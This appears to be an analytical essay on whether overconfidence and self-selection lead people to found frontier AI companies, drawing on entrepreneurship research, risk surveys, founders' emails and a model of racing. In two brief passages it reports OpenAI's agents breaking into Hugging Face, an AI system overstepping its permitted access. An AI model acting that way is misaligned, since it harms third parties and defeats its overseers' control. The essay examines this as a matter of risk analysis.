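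Persisting against the odds can be reasonable. Åstebro (2003), in *The return to independent invention*, calculated the returns on 1,091 inventions. Only 75 reached the market, and 60 percent of those lost money. The typical inventor lost money, but six inventions earned returns above 1,400 percent, and an investment in the whole collection would have earned 11.4 percent a year before tax. That is more than a safe investment paid, though less than early-stage venture capital funds earned over the long run. An inventor who knew these figures might still carry on because she liked the small chance of a fortune, and her choice would then reflect her values rather than a mistaken belief.

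Surveys of founders raise a similar difficulty. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a 1980s survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs, in which 81 percent gave their own business at least a 70 percent chance of success and a third were certain of it. Only 39 percent rated the chances of similar businesses that highly. This gap suggests overplacement. But a 70 percent chance of success is less absurd than people often make it sound. About half of new American firms close within four years, but the owners regard only about two thirds of those closures as failures, which puts the failure rate at about a third.

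Founders seem to be unusually optimistic. Nesta's *Optimism and entrepreneurship* describes a survey of 6,000 American entrepreneurs, who were more likely to be optimistic than people of similar age, wealth and education. Hogarth and Karelaia conclude from earlier research that entrepreneurs' attitudes to risk are much like everyone else's, although most of that research left out people whose businesses had already failed. These findings give modest support to the view that founders differ from other people more in their beliefs than in their values.

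### Excess entry without bias

Hogarth and Karelaia show that many entrants to a market can be overconfident and fail even if the people who considered entering were not overconfident on average. In their model, each person succeeds only if her skill is above some threshold. She doesn't know her skill, so she relies on an estimate that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and enters if the expected payoff based on that estimate is positive.

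They simulated 50,000 populations of 100 people for each version of the model. In one version, only the most skilled 16 percent could succeed, and people's estimates of their own skill were very accurate, with a correlation of 0.9 with true skill. Still, 8 percent of those who entered failed. All of them had overestimated their skill, by an average of 0.9 standard deviations. People who underestimated themselves stayed out, so a researcher studying failed businesses would not find them.

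In another version, about 22 percent of entrants to the same small market failed even though the average person underrated her skill by 0.9 standard deviations. Estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with true skill. Researchers who find in interviews that failed founders overrated themselves may therefore be wrong to conclude that entrepreneurs are an overconfident type of person.

Hogarth and Karelaia use "excess entry" loosely, though, because they count every failed entrant, including those who made a good bet and lost. In the unbiased version of their model, people enter only when they can expect to gain, so entrants as a group make money. The model explains why failed entrants look overconfident in hindsight, but it doesn't explain losses by entrants as a group, which would be much better evidence of a shared mistake.

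In Van den Steen's model, rational people tend to choose actions they overrate, which can also lead most of them to think they are better than others. Suppose one driver believes that safety depends on keeping a distance, and another believes that it depends on quick reactions. Each practises what she thinks matters, so each becomes the safer driver by her own standard. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* uses the same mechanism to explain why two partners often claim shares of a joint success that add up to more than 100 percent.

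Whether this is a bias depends on whether people could have corrected it. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, as if they were unaware of the optimizer's curse. The effect was stronger when there were more options, when the options' values were more uncertain and when the options were closer in value. In this account, people can be too optimistic without being vain or wanting to justify a decision afterwards. But someone who understood the problem could avoid the mistake by lowering their estimates before choosing.

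People can also make this kind of mistake when they learn from others. Barron, Huck and Jehiel, in *Everyday econometricians*, studied an investment game in which players saw how other investors' projects had turned out, but not how the rejected projects would have done. Investors usually carry out the projects that look best to them, so the visible results are better than those of a typical project. Players who ignored this became too optimistic.

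### Promotion and luck

Besides choosing to enter an industry themselves, overconfident people may be more likely to be chosen as leaders, even if organisations don't mean to favour them. In a 2008 model by the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, managers compete to become chief executive, and the company promotes on the basis of results. Some managers think their information is more precise than it is, so they underestimate risk and take more of it. Their results are more extreme in both directions, so the best result is more likely to be one of theirs.

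For example, suppose ten managers are equally able, and nine of them get results with a standard deviation of 1. The tenth underestimates risk and chooses projects with twice that spread. He has about a 24 percent chance of producing the best result, compared with 10 percent if he were like the others. He is just as likely to produce the worst result, but if the company promotes whoever does best, he is still more likely to be promoted than any of the others.

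Goel and Thakor find that some overconfidence is good for shareholders, because it offsets a manager's reluctance to risk her own career. In their model, the board also dismisses a chief executive who is far too confident. That protects shareholders, but it wouldn't protect people outside the company, whose losses don't show up in its results.

Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2024), in *Selecting the Best*, show that an organisation that wants to find its most able member should favour early winners in the final selection, even when performance is almost entirely luck, because an early win is still slight evidence of ability. But if some people win early because they take more risk, this policy will tend to advance them too.

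Founders need investors rather than promotions. Hogarth and Karelaia note that venture capitalists focus most on the management team and, among other things, look for self-confidence in the founder. Promotion and investor selection are both plausible ways for confident people to reach the top, but the calculations are based on models and don't measure how many real chief executives got there by taking risks they had underestimated.

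### Oil leases

The oil leases that gave the winner's curse its name should provide the clearest test of whether entrants lose money as a group. In 1983 the economist Walter Mead and two colleagues published the returns on 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico, sold between 1954 and 1969. Only about 22 percent were profitable. At a discount rate of 12.5 percent a year, the average lease lost about $192,000. These returns suggest that oil companies bid too much over those 15 years.

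In 1987, Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau studied sales from the same period and found that the winning companies made money on average. They used a discount rate of 5 percent after inflation, which may explain a large part of the disagreement. Oil revenue of $100 that arrives in 15 years is worth $17 today at 12.5 percent and $48 at 5 percent, so the same lease can easily be a bad investment at the higher rate and a good one at the lower rate.

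But Hendricks and colleagues also found that winners lost money on average when more than six companies bid for a tract. This is what we would expect from the winner's curse, and it resembles the laboratory auctions in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money. The losses could also have happened without any mistake in bidding, because companies didn't know in advance how many rivals would bid for each tract. A bid that was sensible against three expected rivals would tend to lose money if eight turned up, and companies were most likely to have expected too few rivals on the tracts that drew many bidders.

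The companies were experts with their own money at stake, and on average they seem to have made a profit. The losses came mostly where competition was heaviest. The oil evidence seems to fit a mistake that experienced bidders partly correct, but correct least well when they have the most rivals. It doesn't support the idea that whoever wins a contest must have made a bad mistake.

### Would the same mistakes occur in AI?

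The experiments and the inventors' records make it likely that some people will start AI companies because they overrate their chances of success. This affects public risk mainly by increasing the number of developers. None of the studies measured whether people who overrate their chances also underestimate the harm they might do to others. The inventors who ignored good advice mostly lost their own time and money.

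In a market, a company can often succeed by being better than its rivals, but the most careful AI developer may still not be careful enough to prevent a catastrophe. The people who chose the hard quiz show how a developer might correctly conclude that it is safer than its competitors and still greatly overestimate how safe it is. The quiz results alone can't establish that AI developers do this, but they show that being right about one's rank is poor evidence of being right about the danger.

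Markets correct optimism about profit only partly, though better than they correct optimism about safety. They remove people who were wrong, but they don't stop others from making the same mistake and taking their place. Cain and colleagues point out that industries with persistently high rates of entry also have persistently high rates of exit.

A developer learns very little about the risk of a rare catastrophe from years without one. Suppose she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1 percent a year. Ten years without one would be 99 percent likely at the lower figure and 90 percent likely at the higher, so after ten such years she should raise her probability for the lower figure only from 50 percent to 52 percent. Her company may have earned a great deal of money in the meantime.

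Some AI harms are corrected quickly. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces already give companies a reason to prevent small accidents and accidents that hurt their own customers. If an AI system deletes its users' files, those users will switch to another system. Customers have much less reason to punish a company for a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hit other people. Trout thinks overconfidence and the winner's curse are common in frontier AI because the industry is young and has many start-ups backed by venture capital. That claim relies partly on evidence from other industries, as discussed above, and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.

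Smaller failures can supply some of the missing feedback. OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although no catastrophe had occurred. Developers can learn about a catastrophe from such an incident only if similar faults could cause both. These incidents help least with dangers that first appear in more capable systems, because today's failures may look nothing like a catastrophic one.

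## Are the people who build frontier AI more optimistic about its safety than others?

If the people who build frontier AI tend to be optimists, the heads of AI companies should give lower probabilities of catastrophe than other well-informed people do. The figures they have given in public are not especially low, and some are at least as high as the typical AI researcher's estimate. But interviewers and pollsters have asked about different events over different periods, and nobody seems to have asked the same question of staff at frontier AI companies and similar people elsewhere.

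### What company leaders have said

Yudkowsky and Soares quote several leaders on the If Anyone Builds It website. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, lists probabilities of "doom" that well-known people have given, but without dates or exact wording. The table combines the two:

| Leader | When | Statement | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 or earlier | "between 10 and 25 percent" | Something goes "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
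| Elon Musk, xAI | 2025 or earlier | 10–30 percent | "Doom", not defined | None given |
| Elon Musk, xAI | June 2025 | "Most likely it'll be good" | AI's effect on humanity | None given |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | Undated | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2015 | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Superhuman AI ends humanity | None given |

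These statements are hard to compare even with one another. The event Amodei described could include a disaster that humanity survives, so his figure is not an estimate of extinction. He added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that "everything goes fine". Legg's figure covers only the year after human-level AI arrives, and his range is so wide that it is consistent with almost any view. Musk's two statements are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 30 percent can still think a good outcome is more likely.

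In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He did not put a number on the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has no figure for Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind or Mark Zuckerberg. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing that risk should be "a global priority" but did not estimate it.

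All the numbers in the table predate the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show what the leaders believe now. The clearest recent figure is from a safety researcher at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His estimate covers a fixed number of years, unlike the leaders' statements in the table.

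### Researchers, forecasters and the public

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered 2,778 researchers.

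The table compares these surveys with two others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good track records in forecasting. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults.

| Group | When asked | Event and period | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
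| AI researchers | 2023 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no period | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | Same as for the experts | Median 70% |
| American adults | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity, no period | 53% call it somewhat or very likely |

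Amodei's range is for the outcome closest to the one the researchers were asked about. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey put the risk at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. Amodei's range therefore runs from their median to their upper quartile. His outcome is broader than theirs, but if it is only slightly more likely, he is a little more worried than the typical AI researcher.

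The gap between the researchers' quartiles implies that their estimates have a spread of about 2.6 in log-odds, wider than the 1.5 that the earlier calculations assumed for developers. Some of that spread is probably noise from people who picked a round number in a hurry. But if we drew six company heads at random from these researchers, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least one put the risk at 1 percent or less. An industry could easily have a very optimistic developer without any self-selection.

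The experts' 62 percent can't be compared with Amodei's figure, because an accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that ends civilization. The YouGov poll doesn't show that most Americans put the chance that AI destroys humanity above 50 percent, because someone who puts it at 20 percent might well call that "somewhat likely".

The wording of a question can also affect forecasts more than any difference between groups. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines were as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098, 56 years later, when a similar-sounding question asked when every occupation could be automated.

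The choice of whom to ask can also change the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, gave an average answer of 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent for AI researchers in 2023. People who go to an event about AI catastrophe are presumably more worried than people who don't. Even members of a less obviously selected group can disagree widely. In a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, while others called it low or refused to guess, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

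A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Portfolio cites, asked AI experts and American adults the same question. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. The question concerned AI's overall effect, including on jobs and daily life, so experts might expect larger benefits while agreeing with the public about catastrophe. In the decision rule, they might differ about *B* but not about *p*. Most of the experts also don't run or work for frontier developers.

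### Company staff compared with academics

AI Impacts surveyed people who publish research, and frontier AI companies have been publishing less, so the group thinks its sample probably includes too few researchers from those companies. The survey is better evidence about people who might have joined these companies than about those who did.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, does separate the two kinds of researcher. He surveyed 111 people, among them 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

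| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

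People in industry were slightly less worried than academics on the first three statements and slightly more cautious on the other two. The gap of 0.3 on whether people overstate the risks is about what we would expect from chance in groups this small. Field also asked how soon we should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. In industry, 36 percent wanted it as soon as possible, compared with 23 percent of academics, but that gap would have almost disappeared if two of the industry respondents had answered differently.

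"Industry" in this survey means any engineer or researcher who works on AI for a company, including someone who builds a shop's recommendation system and may know no more than an academic about what frontier developers are doing. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people in industry are more optimistic, and provides almost none about people at frontier AI companies. The clear difference is between safety researchers and everyone else, and that difference partly reflects who chooses to work on safety.

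The non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but they are not a representative sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two of the interviewees' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10 percent, which he finds absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50 percent. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to accept, and that safety staff are over-represented.

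### How an optimist can give a high estimate

A simple version of the selection argument predicts that people who build AI think it is safe. Amodei's high estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe contradicts this, unless he is exaggerating. But he could give a high estimate without being pessimistic in the sense that matters for selection, because the estimate depends on both how likely he thinks it is that anyone will build very powerful AI and how dangerous he thinks that AI would be.

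Suppose an academic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone builds such a system by 2050, and a 40 percent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if built. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. A founder who puts the two figures at 90 and 15 percent has an overall estimate of 13.5 percent. In a survey of overall estimates, the founder would look more worried than the academic, despite thinking the technology is less than half as dangerous.

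The second belief is the one that matters for the decision to build. The ten teams' estimates were of this kind, since each team judged how likely its system was to cause a disaster if built. Interviewers and survey teams have mostly asked for the combined figure. Legg's answer, a range of 5 to 50 percent, is the only one in the first table that assumes human-level AI has arrived.

People who run AI companies probably have a higher estimate of the first probability. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far less progress than the heads of leading AI companies do. Somebody who thinks powerful AI is centuries away has little reason to found a company to build it. Self-selection could therefore raise founders' overall estimates of catastrophe while lowering their estimates of how dangerous the technology is. Nobody has shown that it does,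 and the argument would be another way of protecting the theory from awkward facts if it were untestable. But researchers could test it by asking everyone for both probabilities separately.

The result also depends on whom we compare the builders with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives risk estimates above 80 percent for Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and above 95 percent for Yudkowsky. Amodei and Musk are optimists compared with people who have spent years warning about AI, but alarmists compared with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and puts the risk below 0.01 percent. A list of famous people's estimates is likely to include too many extreme ones, because people seldom become famous for moderate views.

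High estimates of the second probability would be harder to reconcile with selection of optimists. They would suggest that developers build because they accept a high level of risk or fear a rival.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is the largest public sign of what people inside the companies think. It calls on the United States government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research, but it doesn't call for a slowdown now. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories want to be able to slow down if they need to.

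By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. Besides safety staff, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, along with recruiters, salespeople and engineers who work on pretraining.

Their comments show a wide range of views. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was adding to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the pace of development was dangerous yet, and Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, thought that deliberate pacing might never be necessary. Somebody who puts the risk at 1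 percent could sign such a statement as readily as somebody who puts it at 50 percent, because people can want protection against a disaster they don't expect.

Anthropic supplied 47 percent of the first day's signatories, although Google employs many times as many people. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, but most of Google's employees don't work on AI. Anthropic's employees could also see that their chief executive had signed, so they had less reason to fear signing would hurt their careers. Nearly a quarter of all signatories stayed anonymous, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing.

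We know even less about the people who didn't sign. Some may think AI is safe, while others may distrust the government, consider the statement too weak or never have read it. The signatures do show that some people at frontier AI companies take the danger seriously, including several who help decide what their companies build. But we can't tell from the number of signatures whether staff are more or less worried than AI researchers elsewhere.

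Those researchers may have become more worried too. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the future. A faster pace and a slower one each got 34 percent, and the current pace got 29 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how far opinion has moved.

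### Do optimists join, or does joining make people optimistic?

Even if a good survey found that company staff were more optimistic than academics, it wouldn't show why. Optimists may be more likely to take the job. But people also dislike believing that their work endangers others, so someone who joins with doubts may gradually argue herself out of them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind seems to have had something similar in mind when she told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

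Randomly assigning people to opposing sides and seeing whether their beliefs change would help separate the two explanations. Competitive debates already assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, and randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against it. The debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare.

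Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side of the debate. One was that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

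At the start of the tournament, before the debaters had sides, the two groups held the same beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed by 7 percentage points, with each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. Debaters also became more confident in their side's case. When they estimated how likely it was to win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference, the two sides' answers differed by 6 points.

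Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't remove the bias. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no detectable effect on the factual beliefs. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but equally biased in their confidence. People can also have this bias while knowing about it, since the competitions' judges predicted it.

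Part of the cause seems to be innocent. Debaters spent their preparation time collecting arguments for their own side, then failed to allow for how one-sided their search had been. An engineer who spends her days working out how to make a system safe could make the same mistake without wishing to deceive herself, because she will know more reasons why her safeguards should work than why they might not.

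The effect was small, about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of 7 points is about 0.29 in log-odds. With a gap of that size, if a critic put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, a developer would put it at 7.7 percent. In the earlier calculation, self-selection alone lowered the centre of developers' estimates from 10 percent to about 2 percent. That calculation used assumed inputs, but it suggests that joining would have to change people's minds much more than 15 minutes of preparation does to matter as much as selection.

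Working at an AI company might well make people more optimistic about safety, as arguing an assigned side can shift debaters' beliefs towards that side. Employees spend years in their role, while debaters spend minutes, and employees have salaries, shares and friends at stake. On the other hand, debaters have to argue for their side, while an engineer can train a model without ever claiming that it is safe. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion, they found only weak signs of bias, so a change in what people believe may not change what they do with their money.

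Joining a frontier AI company could also make some people more worried. Amodei has written long public essays about the dangers of AI, and his company pays safety researchers to look for them. If people come to believe what they argue for, this work could raise their estimates of the risk. Some staff at a company might then have talked themselves into optimism and others into fear, leaving their average estimate close to everyone else's.

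### What data would settle it

The best evidence would come from asking people before they join. Suppose a research group surveyed applicants for jobs at frontier AI companies and asked them again two years later, wherever they ended up. Suppose those who joined put the risk from AI at 6 percent when they applied and 4 percent two years later, while those who went elsewhere put it at 10 percent both times. Of the final 6-point gap, 4 points existed before anyone started work and so came from selection, by the applicants or by the companies that hired them, while the other 2 appeared after people joined.

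Those 2 points could still reflect knowledge rather than bias, because employees see evidence that outsiders don't. Researchers could test this by asking both groups for forecasts that can be checked within months, such as whether outside testers will break a new model's safeguards. If employees were more accurate, their optimism about larger risks would be more credible, although a good record on small failures wouldn't guarantee good judgment about a catastrophe. If they kept expecting fewer failures than occurred, their optimism would look mistaken.

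People who join may also differ from those who don't in ways that a survey doesn't measure. Visa lotteries could help, because chance decides which of a company's foreign recruits can start work. The recruits who lose the lottery wanted the same job and received the same offer as those who win, so the two groups can be compared fairly.

The researchers would also have to follow people who resign. Suppose 80 of a company's 100 employees put the risk at 5 percent and 20 put it at 30 percent, for an average of 10 percent. If ten of the worried employees leave, the average among those who remain falls to 7.8 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of current staff alone would make it look as if working there had reassured people.

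An outside group would need to run the study and keep the answers anonymous, since few employees would want to tell their employer that its main product might kill everyone. The group would also have to report decision-makers' answers separately from those of other staff, because a company whose engineers are as worried as any academic can still release a dangerous system if the few people who approve its releases are not worried.

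## Why do people who fear AI found AI companies?

In 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and later that year he helped found a company to build it. Elon Musk, one of his co-founders, later warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes", and then started another AI company. So people don't enter the field only because they think the technology is safe. Both men expected somebody to build it anyway, and they trusted themselves more than the people likely to do it.

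### What the founders said

OpenAI's founding is the best documented, because Musk later sued the company and its early emails became evidence. *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of these emails, shows that Altman told Musk in May 2015 that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

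Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory founded in 2010. Musk had tried to buy it himself in late 2013, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. In April 2026 he testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life, during a 2015 argument about AI (Fortune, 2026). If Musk's account is right, he and Page differed in their values as well as their beliefs, because Page minded less whether machines replaced people.

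The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle whose history of the company is correct. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the people who wrote them were not yet fighting each other in court.

In the emails, Musk worries at least as much about who will control AI as about whether anyone can. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, later told him they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental work at least as well as people.) Brockman and Sutskever then objected that the structure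 Musk wanted for OpenAI could make him the dictator.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a March 2026 lawsuit against the US Department of Defense, Anthropic said its main principle was that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. The company's lawyers wrote this five years after its founding, in a dispute over military use of its models, so it is weak evidence of what the founders thought when they started the company.

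Musk founded xAI in 2023. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which he and xAI filed against OpenAI, describes xAI's purpose as speeding up scientific research and adds that the company sued partly to make sure AI develops safely. Musk gave a more personal reason in June 2025, according to the If Anyone Builds It website. He said he had dragged his feet because he didn't want to make the Terminator real, then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and he preferred taking part to watching. He didn't claim in that remark that taking part would make AI safer.

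We have less evidence about the founders of the other two companies. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence after leaving OpenAI, and named it after its aim. He has said that it is important to program the first AGIs correctly, because natural selection would otherwise favour systems that put their own survival first. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, gave the very wide range for the risk of extinction quoted earlier. Both men took the danger seriously, but neither explains in these remarks why he thought starting a company was the right response.

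We should not take all of the founders' stated fears at face value, because the safety mission also helped OpenAI recruit. When DeepMind tried to win back OpenAI's new researchers, Altman told Musk they were joking that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. A reader commenting on the emails suggests that people like Musk want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it best, so he would have found fault with any rival. That may well be true, but a founder can be both ambitious and sincerely afraid of AI.

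### The argument for entering

The founders' reasoning depends on three claims, which they have rarely stated all together: somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do, their company would build it more safely, and their joining in will not make other developers much faster or more careless.

Suppose a rival working alone would bring a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and our company alone would bring 10 percent. If we enter and have an even chance of being first, the total risk falls to 15 percent, the average of the two. But competition may lead both companies to cut corners. If that raises each company's risk by more than five points, the total risk will be higher than the 20 percent we would have faced by staying out.

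More generally, let *R* be the rival's risk, *O* our own, *s* our chance of being first, and *x* the risk that the added competition brings to both. The total is then

*R* − *s*(*R* − *O*) + *x*,

so entry helps only if *s*(*R* − *O*) is larger than *x*. A founder can easily overestimate the left-hand side, because errors in it multiply. If our true risk is 16 percent instead of 10, and our chance of being first is a quarter instead of a half, the benefit shrinks from five points to one.

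The condition depends on the difference between the two companies' risks, not on their size. If the rival would bring a 70 percent risk and we would bring 60, our entry again lowers the total by five points, to 65 percent. A founder may therefore conclude that she should build the technology, even if she would never accept a risk above 5 percent when she could keep it from existing.

The example also assumes that only the first system is dangerous. If both companies eventually deploy their systems, and each could independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent, which is higher than if the founder had stayed out. The founder therefore has to believe that a safe system would somehow protect the world from less safe ones that follow.

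### Would someone else have built it?

The 20 percent figure holds only if the rival is certain to build the system. If the rival had only an even chance, the risk without us would be 10 percent. If our entry made it certain that somebody would build one, the risk would rise to 15 percent.

Musk was far from certain that DeepMind would succeed. In February 2016 he thought its chance of success might not pass 50 percent within two or three years, but would probably pass 10 percent. He could plausibly reply that DeepMind or somebody else would have succeeded eventually, but in that case a new company mainly changes when AI arrives. If AI would have arrived in 2045 without OpenAI and arrives in 2030 with it, safety researchers have 15 fewer years to work, and the argument that AI would have been built anyway does little to justify that.

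Altman and Musk could also have tried to restrain all AI developers before they started building. They had been preparing a letter about regulation, but Altman preferred to release it once the new company was under way. He may have expected the letter to carry more weight coming from people who were building AI themselves. But the race still gained a competitor before anyone had tested whether regulation could slow the race.

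The rivals that AI developers cite as a reason to build have changed over time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI researchers now often say China would build the technology if they didn't, and that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. The emails from 2015 and 2016 fit that account, since the founders were worried about DeepMind, Google and Facebook. The change doesn't refute the argument that others will build AI anyway, because there are more competitors now. But people who accepted that argument created several of those competitors, and each new company gives the next founder another rival to cite. Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence both came out of OpenAI, and xAI competes with OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found as a safer alternative to Google.

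Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the same claim in a contest between states. In the usual model, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is better whatever the rival does, provided the rival's choice doesn't depend on one's own. If the rival will copy that choice, racing yields 2 and holding back yields 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival is not certain to race, and that one side can influence the other's choice through cooperation and deterrence.

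That objection is stronger against a government than against a start-up. The United States can offer China a treaty, but in 2015 a group of ten researchers had nothing to offer Google in return for slowing down. The objection applies much better to OpenAI and Anthropic today, because their rivals watch what they do.

### Can every company be the safest?

The founders of several AI companies can each sincerely believe that theirs is the safest, partly because they mean different things by safety. Musk and Altman wanted to prevent any one company from controlling AI, so they planned to spread the technology widely. In January 2016, someone whose name is withheld in the court papers warned Musk that this approach "may increase the risk to the world", because a careless or malicious group could use what OpenAI published. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less as it came closer to building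 AI, and Musk agreed. Openness therefore made the public safer if safety meant keeping DeepMind from controlling AI, but less safe if it meant preventing misuse. Van den Steen's two drivers disagreed in the same way, since each was safer by her own idea of good driving.

Founders can also enter by mistake when they fully agree on what safety means. Suppose twenty groups are considering competing with a rival whose system would bring a 20 percent risk. Each group's system would in fact be just as dangerous. The groups' estimates of their own risk are unbiased but have a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each group expects an even chance of being first and knows that the added competition from its entry would raise the total risk by one percentage point. It therefore enters if it estimates its own risk at below 18 percent.

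On average, about seven of the twenty groups will enter, and they will put their own risk at about 15 percent. All seven expect to make the world safer, but together they raise the risk from 20 percent to 27 percent. Nobody in this example is vain or selfish, and the typical group estimates its own risk correctly. If the groups were also prone to overplacement, and underestimated their own risk by two percentage points on average, ten would enter.

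The seven groups have also made the mistake of overlooking one another. With seven entrants and the original rival, each group's chance of being first is one in eight, so it would have to be eight points safer than the rival to make up for the point of risk it adds. Only about one group in eighteen would think it was that much safer.

### How outsiders rate the companies

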